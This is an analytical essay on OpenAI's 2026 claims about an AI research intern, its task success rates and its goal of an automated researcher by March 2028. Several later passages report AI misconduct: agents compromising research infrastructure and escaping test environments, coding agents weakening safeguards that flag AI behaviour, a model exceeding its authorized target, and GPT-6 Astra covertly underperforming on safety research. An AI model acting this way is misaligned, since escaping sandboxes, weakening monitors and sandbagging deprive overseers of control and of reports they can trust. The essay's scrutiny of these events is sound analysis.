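The day after the post, Gear Live objected that OpenAI had graded its own work. It thought the metrics were probably accurate but complained that nobody outside OpenAI could check them. It advised readers to watch whether better models arrive faster than they used to.

The complaint is fair, but it applies more to some parts of the post than to others. OpenAI would gain little by inventing a spending figure. It could more easily flatter itself through its choices about what counts as an intern, which data to publish, how to judge success, and how to treat uncertain cases. A company can make all of these choices in good faith and still give a more favorable account than an outsider would.

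OpenAI's best defense is that it raised most of the criticisms first. It calls its measurements preliminary and says that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, that computing power has grown alongside the number of experiments, and that overall progress likely won't keep pace with these metrics. It also published the intervention figure, though stopping at the 3.1 would have made it look better.

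OpenAI also explains why it published the measurements. It argues that AGI must be democratically governed, and that the public can't take part in that without knowing how AI is speeding up research inside the companies. It wants such disclosure to become normal and hopes the field will agree on shared ways to measure the speedup. In a post on X reproduced by Popular AI, OpenAI's Kevin Liu wrote that RSI could become the most important contributor to AI capabilities within a few years, and that by default only a few labs would see it happening. That is a good argument for publishing imperfect numbers now, because outsiders can only criticize measurements they can see, as several promptly did with these.

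OpenAI also says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI. PyTorchKR traces this to a proposal for federal regulation that OpenAI published on June 3, 2026. The proposal would require companies to publish transparency reports that cover RSI and to undergo independent third-party audits, though they could remove details to protect security and trade secrets.

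The caveats help readers interpret OpenAI's data and answer the charge that it exaggerated. But readers still have to take the data on trust, so the charge that nobody can check it remains unanswered. The audits that OpenAI recommends would help a great deal, and it could commission one without a law requiring it. It could give an outside group a random sample of sessions, including the uncertain ones, and have people judge which tasks succeeded. The September post mentions no such check.

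Outsiders can test the models' abilities, which is useful but doesn't show how much work the models do at OpenAI. Owen (2026), in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, summarizes the early evidence as "No". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR are more impressed by the trend, and conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Neither result contradicts OpenAI, since a system can be far from automating AI research and still do an intern's share of it. Only OpenAI has the records to show whether its system does that share on the tasks its researchers actually assign.

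## What the success figures show

Constantin reports only one figure from the keynote on how well the intern does its job. Patwardhan said that OpenAI's models finish more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Constantin does not report which tasks OpenAI counted, who chose them, or who decided whether a task was finished, and a listener would need to know all of this to interpret the figure. The success data in OpenAI's September 6 post stop in July.

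The closest match came seven weeks after the keynote, in OpenAI's November 18 follow-up post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. "Jagged" means that the agents do well at some research tasks and badly at others.

### A likely source for "more than a third"

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

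Patwardhan was probably quoting an earlier result of the same measurement, since 35 percent is slightly more than a third and eight hours is a working day. The timing also roughly fits, because steady improvement from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October would have put the agents at 32 percent in September. They would have needed to improve only a little faster than that to pass a third by the keynote.

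If this is the source, "day-long" overstated how long the tasks take. The band starts at half a day, and longer tasks are probably rarer than shorter ones, so a typical task in it might take a person five or six hours. "More than a third of tasks that take between half a day and a day" would have been more accurate.

She could also have been quoting results from a fixed test, a set of tasks with known answers that AI companies often run each new model on. If so, her figure can't be compared with the November figures. A fixed test gives every model the same easy-to-grade tasks, which makes it good for telling whether models have improved. The tasks in the November post are whatever researchers needed that month, which makes them better for telling how useful the agents are.

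One detail slightly favors the first explanation. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex use by OpenAI staff and outside academics, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues sort users' requests by how long an experienced person would need to complete them. They thank Patwardhan for early conversations and feedback, so she knew this way of measuring agents' work.

### What counts as success

In September, OpenAI had an AI agent judge success. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October. Figures for those two months can therefore be compared with each other, but adding October's to the end of September's charts would be a mistake.

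The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. The other 65 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks therefore include some that an agent finished after a person corrected it. There may be many of these, since OpenAI found in September that most successes of this length involved an intervention. The summary of Udinmwen's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* (2026), in TechRadar, counts assisted completions as failures. It states that agents fail 75 percent of coding tasks of a certain kind, but OpenAI estimated that they complete 25 percent of those tasks without help.

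Success rates also fall less with task length than one might expect. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. If typical tasks in the two bands take three and six hours, a 46 percent success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 21 percent on the longer ones, but OpenAI estimates 35 percent. Part of the reason is probably that tasks differ in kind, so agents nearly always finish some and nearly always fail at others, whatever their length. Researchers are probably also choosier about the long tasks they hand over.

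OpenAI's definition of the intern includes tasks of a few days, but neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a success rate for anything over eight hours. The rate falls by about a quarter from the shorter band to the longer one, and the reported figures are compatible with very different results on three-day tasks. If the rate kept falling by a quarter each time the length doubled, agents would finish about 20 percent of those tasks unaided. If agents instead had a constant chance of failing in each hour, they would finish between 1 and 2 percent.

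### Good at watching, worse at building

OpenAI also estimated success rates by type of work for August 1 to October 18. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Working on serving code is unsurprisingly harder for agents than monitoring a training run. The code has to be fast as well as correct, and it depends on details of the chips and the model that may not be written down anywhere. Monitoring mostly involves reading logs and looking for known signs of trouble, such as a sudden jump in the model's error.

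The 79 percent may also overstate how well the agent monitors training runs, because most runs are fine most of the time. If 79 of 100 runs had no fault, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right about 79 of them but catch no faults. OpenAI may well score monitoring in a way that rules this out, for example by counting only runs where something went wrong. But for monitoring, the share of real faults the agent catches matters more than the share of tasks it completes.

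### How researchers' choices affect the rates

OpenAI cautions in EconoTimes that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to the agents, so the rise since March doesn't isolate a change in ability. The success rates for two types of work, 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code, show how large this effect could be. If a quarter of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would complete 38.5 percent of the total. If researchers then switched to three quarters monitoring, the rate would rise to 65.5 percent without any improvement in the agents' ability.

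The mix of tasks at OpenAI probably did change, though not by that much. People who change fields have different tasks to hand over, and the company's tally of work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent from January through September, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes this growth to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident.

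The success rate can also stay flat while the agents improve a lot, because researchers give a better model tasks they would never have given the old one. Outside OpenAI, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues. If OpenAI's researchers became similarly ambitious, the rise from 13 to 35 percent understates how much the agents improved.

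Selection is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also found rapid improvement this year, and their tests of public models don't depend on what OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate. But there is no good way to tell how much of OpenAI's increase comes from better agents and how much from better delegation.

Selection also affects which tasks "a third" refers to. If Patwardhan's figure comes from delegated tasks, it leaves out the tasks researchers kept for themselves, though her audience could easily have understood her to mean all the day-long tasks in AI research. Suppose a lab has 100 such tasks in a month and its researchers give 40 of them to agents. If the agents complete 35 percent of those, they finish 14 of the lab's 100 tasks.

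### What a one-in-three success rate is worth

Finishing a third of long tasks can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how long it takes to find out which third.

Suppose a researcher gives agents twelve tasks that would each take eight hours by hand. The agents succeed at four, which saves 32 hours. The researcher does the other eight by hand, as they would have without the agents. But the agents' reports on failed attempts are often as confident as those on successful ones, so the researcher has to check all twelve. If each check takes an hour, the researcher still saves 20 hours. At 2 hours 40 minutes per check, the researcher saves no time, and if checks take longer than that, using the agents is slower than doing all the tasks by hand.

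The break-even checking time is the success rate multiplied by the length of the task. For a six-hour task at the March rate of 13 percent, it was 47 minutes, which is a short time to review most of a day of someone else's work. At the October rate of 35 percent, it was 2 hours 6 minutes. Many tasks that weren't worth delegating in the spring would have been worth it by the fall, even if checking them took just as long.

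The example assumes that failures yield nothing and that the researcher has to check everything personally. Each row below changes one thing about it.

| Assumption | Hours saved before checking | Tasks to check | Checking time per task at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32 | 12 | 2 h 40 min |
| Each failure leaves two hours' worth of usable work | 48 | 12 | 4 h |
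| An automatic test rejects six of the eight failures | 32 | 6 | 5 h 20 min |
| Half an hour of help rescues four of the failures | 62 | 12 | 5 h 10 min |
| Writing the instructions takes half an hour per task | 26 | 12 | 2 h 10 min |

Partial results are common in research. An agent that fails to fix a training bug may still have ruled out the four most likely causes. Quick tests help even more, because they spare the researcher from looking at most of the bad attempts. They work well for code that crashes or gives the wrong output on a known example, but they don't catch an experiment that runs without errors and measures the wrong thing. Agents also sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the work.

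The row about help probably best reflects how OpenAI's researchers work, since they often step in. It is also a reason not to treat unaided completion as the main measure of an intern's value.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff interviewed for the November post complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment. Slop looks fine at first but turns out to be poor, so it is the kind of failure that takes the most work to check. Some failures also do damage, and one of these could outweigh the benefit of many successful tasks. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October 20, in which two of the company's own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

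By October, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at API list prices, up 62 percent from September. At the 90th percentile it was worth $23,000, more than double September's figure. OpenAI says the increase may reflect more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, as well as more activity. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

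### Whether researchers think it's worth it

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. This avoids some of the problems with the success rates, because researchers should factor in the time they spend checking bad code. In the survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. EconoTimes adds that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's computing power for the agents.

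Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is one of the few published numbers that bear on the original 2025 goal of making researchers meaningfully faster. The figure is rough, though, because no one was going to lose any colleagues, and people are bad at judging trade-offs they will never face. Three months is also short enough that a team could put off work that needed the missing people. Still, researchers would not have answered this way if they thought the agents took more time than they saved.

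The interviews suggest that completion rates also miss some of what agents contribute. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. One useful insight could be worth more than hundreds of finished tasks without affecting the success rate. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

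### The 100 math problems

Patwardhan also said that OpenAI's models had helped solve more than 100 math problems that had been open for decades. The most relevant published record is OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced results from an internal model on October 6, a week after the keynote. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model.

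None of these totals is 100, but they make her count easy to believe. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved. For another 27 percent, the model proved special cases, such as a result for some dimensions when the original problem asks about all of them. 42 percent of the results, or about 156, come with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so even a strict count passes 100. It is unclear how many of those problems had been open for decades, and how many OpenAI had already solved by September 29. Leech and colleagues also count 90 results on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI models, so Patwardhan may have been counting only the better-known ones.

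"Helped" understates the model's role, at least in the October results, for which people chose the problems and the model did the mathematics. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of these results from a single prompt. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the other prompts contained. "Solve" may be a slight overstatement if Patwardhan included special cases.

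The 372 results come from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9 percent. That is far below the one-third rate Patwardhan gave for research tasks, yet mathematicians treated the release as a historic event. The low rate hardly matters because each result took little computing power, on average about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a computer can check a proof once it is in Lean.

One proof in the October release shows how much reading this saves. The paper is 199 pages long and concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement in Lean is nine lines. A mathematician has to read those nine lines to make sure the computer checked the right claim, but can then be confident the theorem is true without reading the paper. In terms of the twelve tasks above, checking takes minutes and almost never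 cancels the gain.

Even mathematics is slow to check when there is no complete formal proof. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Even when a proof is correct, people still have to work to understand it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's AI-written manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and described asking outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

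### Why math is limited evidence about AI experiments

No tool can check an AI experiment the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose an agent changes how a model trains, and the model's score on a test rises from 70 to 71 percent. The change may have worked, or the new model may have had a luckier random start, some of the test questions may have leaked into its training data, or the agent may have tuned the new version more carefully than the old one. To find out, a researcher has to repeat both runs several times and look through the data and code. Even then, an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one, and testing that can take thousands of GPUs, so nobody could run 4,000 large experiments and keep the best 9 percent.

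Automatic checking probably also helps models become better at math during training. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and a proof checker can separate good attempts from bad ones as often as needed without a person. No one has a similarly quick and reliable way to check whether an experiment was worth running. It would therefore be natural for a model to be much better at math than at research judgment, and the complaints from OpenAI's own staff fit that. The math results also came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which may not be the one its researchers were using for their daily work.

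The math results are still important evidence that AI can come up with ideas as well as carry them out, which many people doubt. Proving a theorem that people have failed to prove for decades takes ideas. Success on open math problems should also carry over fairly well to AI research problems that are close to mathematics, such as finding an algorithm that does the same calculation in fewer steps.

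But tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for agents. Serving code is easier to check than most of what an AI lab produces, since a test can show whether the model still gives the same answers and whether it gives them faster. Yet OpenAI's agents finished only a quarter of their serving tasks alone.

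## The next step: an automated researcher by March 2028

On September 6, OpenAI wrote that it was making "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the month Altman and Pachocki had named in their 2025 livestream. That deadline was about 18 months away at the time of DevDay. Press reports of the keynote quote Altman on the intern but not on what OpenAI plans to build next.

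In the following weeks, Altman talked more about whether AI is worth the risk than about dates. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in early October he argued the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. He was arguing against a call for slower development from Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. On October 29, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he told the interviewer John Collison that his field had not "done a great job of explaining to people" why it thinks the potential downsides are worth it. The benefits of an automated AI researcher are hard to explain because they would reach the public only through the models and discoveries it led to.

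### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has kept the date since 2025 but changed the description. In the livestream, Pachocki described a fully automated researcher that could complete larger projects autonomously. OpenAI wrote in a June 8, 2026 post that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research", working "in tandem with our own researchers". By September, the goal was a system that works "under human supervision" to advance alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models.

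The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* described the June wording as a retreat from fully autonomous research. That seems half right, because doing a fraction of the research alongside people is a much easier goal than doing whole projects alone. But Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main goals, and they described the "significant fraction" as where they believed OpenAI would be by then. A company could have a system able to run whole projects and still use it for only some of its work.

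The Decoder left open whether OpenAI made the change for technical or social reasons. Altman and Pachocki gave social reasons, writing that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role would include "deciding what is worth doing".

The wording will matter in 2028, when OpenAI has to decide whether it has met the goal. "A significant fraction" could mean a quarter, and by Anthropic's estimate, AI was already leading that much of its research and development in August 2026. A system that met the June description could fall far short of the 2025 description. The September description is somewhere in between, but "supervision" is as vague as "direction" was in the definition of the intern. It could mean approving every experiment or reading a report once a month. As with the intern, the post doesn't include a test the system has to pass.

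### What a researcher does that an intern doesn't

Training runs for large models sometimes become unstable, meaning the model's error suddenly jumps and the run may have to restart from an earlier point. A lab could ask an intern to train a small model with three different settings and report which one produced the fewest jumps, a task that is finished when all three runs are.

A researcher would get a request more like "make our training runs more stable". They would have to work out whether the instability comes from the data, the chips or the training method, and decide which to investigate first with the GPUs available. After two weeks of ambiguous results, they would have to decide whether to keep going. If a fix worked on a small model, they would have to judge whether it would also work on one a hundred times larger. They might conclude that the instability does too little harm to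 be worth fixing, and that the team should work on something else.

Of Epoch AI's six phases, the intern mostly handles building and running, while the researcher also has to decide, design and analyze. OpenAI wrote in September that people still do the deciding and judging, and also choose "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". An automated researcher would presumably take over some of the deciding and judging but leave the choices about scaling, pausing and deployment to people, or "under human supervision" would mean very little. In November, OpenAI still called humans "central to AI development", according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

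Judgment is likely to be harder to train than coding, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts with clear outcomes, and long projects offer few. One agent working around the clock could make more than 4,000 attempts at a half-hour coding task in three months, and a computer could mark each one right or wrong. In the same time, the agent could finish only one three-month project. If the project failed, it would be hard to tell whether the agent had chosen badly or just been unlucky.

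Companies do have ways around this. A lab could use its records of thousands of past experiments to train a model to predict, from the plan alone, which ones worked. That would teach the model part of what an experienced researcher knows, though mostly about the kinds of experiment the lab already runs. OpenAI's staff have also credited Codex with some of the key insights behind a recent model, so agents already have some research ability.

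The other difference is how long the system has to keep working. In the small study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents drifted from their instructions and failed to abandon dead ends within six days. A project of several months gives both problems far more time to occur.

According to OpenAI's figures, agents finished 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October. A three-month project is about 520 hours of work for one person, nearly 90 times as long as a typical task in that range. As a rough estimate, agents would have to double the length of the tasks they can handle about every 2.6 months to do as well on three-month projects by March 2028.

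Agents may have been improving nearly that fast. In March, they finished 23 percent of tasks that take a person around three hours. If success rates fall as slowly for tasks longer than eight hours as they do for shorter ones, agents in October could have finished 23 percent of 17-hour tasks. The task length they can handle at that success rate would then have doubled every 2.8 months, and at that pace they would reach three-month projects in about April 2028. If agents instead have the same chance of failing in every hour of work, they could have finished 23 percent of tasks only up to about eight hours long in October. The doubling time would then be 4.7 months, and they would reach three-month projects in about April 2029.

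Neither date deserves much confidence. Both assume that a trend from seven months of data will continue for another year and a half, and the data depend partly on what researchers choose to delegate. The calculation also treats a three-month project as a very long intern task, when the hard part may be choosing the right project. But it suggests that OpenAI's date isn't absurd, at least for projects that someone else has defined well.

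### Why research speeds up less than coding

Faster coding saves only the time researchers spent coding, and experiments still need GPUs. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Economists have a simple standard model of how two inputs combine to produce an output, called the Cobb–Douglas function. For AI research, it could be written as P = Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ, where P is the rate of progress, L is the amount of labor (human and AI), and C is computing power. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labor matters compared with computing power. If they matter equally, a is 0.5. Quadrupling labor without adding computing power then doubles the rate of progress, and a tenfold increase in the rate requires a hundred times as much labor.

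In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would accept losing either 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of computing power to keep their agents. These answers give a rough estimate of a. If the two losses are equally bad, then 0.6ᵃ = 0.7¹⁻ᵃ, so a is about 0.41. Either loss would slow the team by about 19 percent, so agents worth that loss must speed it up by about 23 percent.

That is much less than the 1.7 times that the headcount answer implies for each person's productivity, but both can be true. Each person can get 1.7 times as much done while the team, with no more GPUs than before, progresses only 1.23 times as fast.

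The estimate depends on a survey, and METR (2026) has given reasons to distrust surveys like it. In May, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

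A more direct approach is to measure how fast a lab's models improve. METR did this for Anthropic in a report published on November 5. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR couldn't compare the same lab with and without AI help, and Anthropic removed from the published report much of the evidence METR relied on most. Still, the report is better evidence than the survey, because an outside group measured the results of the research rather than relying on researchers' impressions. If METR is right, agents may already be speeding up progress by more than 23 percent, at least at Anthropic.

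AI could also help labs do more research with limited computing power. If an agent finds a training method that needs half as many calculations, the lab can run twice as many experiments on the GPUs it already has. Better code for running models would help in the same way, but OpenAI's agents did worst at that kind of work in the fall.

Human attention is harder to scale. If properly checking a finished project takes a researcher one day, that researcher can check five projects a week, however many the agents complete. To keep up, the lab can hire more people, let agents check each other's work, or check less carefully, but only hiring keeps human supervision as strong as it was.

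Supervisors also have to stay good at the work. Altman told Collison about a "crazy moment" when Codex went down at OpenAI. When Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman replied, "Not all the way," but said the outage had made him wonder what would happen if people couldn't code. A researcher who hasn't run an experiment by hand for two years may struggle to notice when an agent runs one badly.

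### How the date compares with other evidence

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This is the closest thing to a published measure of how much of a lab's research AI already does. According to The Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. That is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, and arguably to what OpenAI means by an automated researcher, except that it applies to tasks rather than projects.

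Anthropic's estimate covers all of its research and development, whereas OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks its researchers chose to hand over. But Anthropic based its estimate partly on ratings generated by Claude, the system it was assessing.

Anthropic also weights each task by the human working time it takes, so its estimate, like OpenAI's token counts, gives little weight to short decisions with large consequences. Claude could lead 90 percent of the work by this measure while people made every important choice. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is remarkable, but labs will tend to automate the easiest work first, and the remaining 74 percent probably includes most of the work that requires judgment.

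The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects faster progress than OpenAI does. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives its authors' unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a harder goal than OpenAI's, since an automated researcher could be useful without matching the best people in the field. If the group is right, OpenAI could reach its goal months early.

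However, they had changed their minds quickly. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast isn't fully independent of the kind of company data already described and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

METR's other November analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, uses a different kind of evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Using figures OpenAI published for its own models, METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

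This is a result of research, not a measure of the code or running time that went into it. One would expect it if agents were making researchers much more productive, but also if people had found a few very good ideas. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, and a model can get much better at predicting code without getting better at deciding what to study.

Epoch AI had earlier summarized the evidence on whether AI could automate AI research as "No", and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant abilities were improving fast. Both findings are consistent with OpenAI's date, which leaves more than a year for AI to gain this ability. On this evidence, March 2028 looks reasonable, perhaps late, for a system that can carry out a well-specified project from start to finish. There is much less evidence on whether such a system would choose its projects well.

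### The July incident and the pause

All of these forecasts assume that OpenAI continues this work. In its September post, the company wrote that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. It added that the possible benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision to proceed should depend on keeping humans in control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI promised to slow or stop development of any system it can't adequately safeguard.

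OpenAI had already had to act on that promise. In July 2026, its agents were at the center of a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, in a brief independent investigation, later examined how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs the isolated environments it uses for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

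OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, while some remained paused. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

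The pause is evidence that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work for safety reasons. But it came after agents had caused harm, and it lasted only two weeks, which is a small delay when the next deadline is a year and a half away. A harder test would be a problem that OpenAI couldn't fix in a month, especially if a competitor was about to release a better model.

OpenAI may not get to make the decision alone. EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and that the state is asking a court to require safeguards.

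### Where the computing power went in August

OpenAI added a second set of restrictions on August 7, this time because it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. It began requiring researchers to run Astra only in higher-security research environments.

In the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that, for every 100 GPUs allocated before the change, Astra-class models went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 88. The total fell by about 2 percent.

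OpenAI concludes that when it restricts one model, its researchers use the GPUs for other work. This is unsurprising, since idle GPUs are expensive and a large lab always has experiments waiting. A restriction on the most capable model can therefore make that model safer to work with while barely slowing the lab down. Much of what researchers learn by training a weaker model also applies to a stronger one, so some of the redirected work probably still helped OpenAI progress toward an automated researcher.

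The 2 percent figure probably understates how much the substitution hurt OpenAI. If the other experiments had been just as valuable, researchers could have been running them already. The data also cover only one week, and a year-long restriction might have a larger effect because researchers would use up their best alternatives.

Still, anyone who wants to slow AI research, including OpenAI, would have to consider how else the GPUs would be used. OpenAI makes this point too, and suggests that debates about the pace of AI should cover how best to use the computing power freed by new controls. Safety research is one obvious use, but it is unlikely to get much of that computing power unless someone decides in advance that it should.

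### GPT-6.1 Astra and staying "way ahead"

Altman and Pachocki have both argued for caution. In his September essay, quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd" for anyone who grasps the stakes. Kahn reported that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. In June, he and Altman had proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. Altman said in mid-September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

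OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits with this. Constantin reports that Altman also told CNBC on the day of the keynote that he wasn't aware of any other incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach. If the model's flaws were as slight as he described, OpenAI held back a finished product over a fairly small problem. The decision was less of a sacrifice than it might have been, though, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

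Altman said in that interview that safety work has to stay "way ahead of capabilities". Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that it can't assume safety will even keep pace. If both are right, OpenAI should expect that it may have to stop before it has an automated researcher. Nobody at OpenAI has explained how to tell whether safety is way ahead, or how far behind it would have to fall before the company gave up on its March 2028 goal.

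Altman's argument in October that the world should accept some risks can be consistent with this standard, because the examples Revell reports are misuse, scams and hacks. Society can recover from most scams, but losing control of a system that is improving itself might be irreversible, so one can accept the former risk and still refuse the latter. However, the Hugging Face incident shows that a hack can be an early sign of losing control.

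### Using AI to make AI safe

OpenAI's main answer to the problem is to use AI for alignment research. In June it wrote that it will need AI systems to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment, and in September that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If alignment has to keep up with research that AI has made much faster, people probably can't do all of it by hand.

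There is some evidence that OpenAI can train particular kinds of bad behavior out of its models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model that passes could still fail in ways nobody has thought to look for.

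In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. This is a central concern for the plan, because a lab that automates its research with such a model could speed up capabilities while its safety work fell behind. The lab might not notice, because weak alignment research can look like honest work on a hard problem. An agent that openly refused would do less damage, since its supervisors would know to give the work to someone else.

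The problem would also be harder to catch in an automated researcher than in an intern. If an intern does a three-hour task badly, someone can redo it and compare. If an automated researcher spends three months on an alignment project and finds nothing, a supervisor would have to work out whether there was anything to find, which might take another three months. OpenAI could test agents on safety problems whose answers it already knows. That would measure their effort on old problems, but the company needs the automated researcher for new ones.

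## How developers and the press received the claim

Most people who wrote about DevDay didn't address these questions, because they wrote about products and didn't mention the intern. OpenAI's September 6 post had made the same claim at much greater length, and some of the writers who covered that post examined more closely what the claim meant.

### What reporters led with on September 29

The Next Web was the exception. Constantin put the intern in her headline and opening sentence, and turned to Dots only after reporting what Altman and Patwardhan had said about research. She had room to do this because The Next Web covered Dots, the full list of launches and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in separate articles. The other outlets had to pick a focus for a single article, and they picked products.

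Scribner of Axios listed the five announcements that "stuck out the most" from more than 20. He thought they showed OpenAI moving from AI that answers questions to AI that "takes on jobs". He left out the research intern, which would have illustrated this shift well but wasn't open to his readers for sign-up.

Huamani opened her Associated Press report with Dots and the security concerns Altman had not raised, and she didn't mention the intern. Jewiss (2026) called Dots the headline feature in *Everything OpenAI Announced At DevDay 2026, Including Its Muse Alternative*, a roundup for the technology site BGR, and spent his opening paragraphs comparing them with rival agents from Meta and SpaceXAI.

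| Report | Time published (San Francisco) | Opens with | Where the intern appears | Safety news it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewiss, BGR | 10:51 am | Dots | Not in the headline or opening | The Hugging Face incident |
| Scribner, Axios | 11:22 am | More than 20 new products | Nowhere | The withheld model and scrutiny of OpenAI's safety |
| Constantin, The Next Web | 11:39 am | The intern | Headline and first paragraphs | The withheld model and Altman's CNBC interview |
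| 赛博禅心 | 11:53 am | The size of the event | Not among the 25 launches | Astra's alignment and safeguards for Dots |
| Huamani, Associated Press | 12:10 pm | Dots and security | Nowhere | The withheld model |

The times matter because the intern probably came up late in the keynote. At 9:27 that morning, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, wrote from his seat that the event would start in half an hour. Jewiss published his roundup less than an hour after that start, with screenshots and an early tester's experience of Dots, so he had presumably prepared much of it beforehand. Shipper opened his review by saying that DevDay had "just kicked off". Altman had probably not reached the intern passage by then, so Shipper's list of the five launches that matter isn't evidence of what he thought of the intern.

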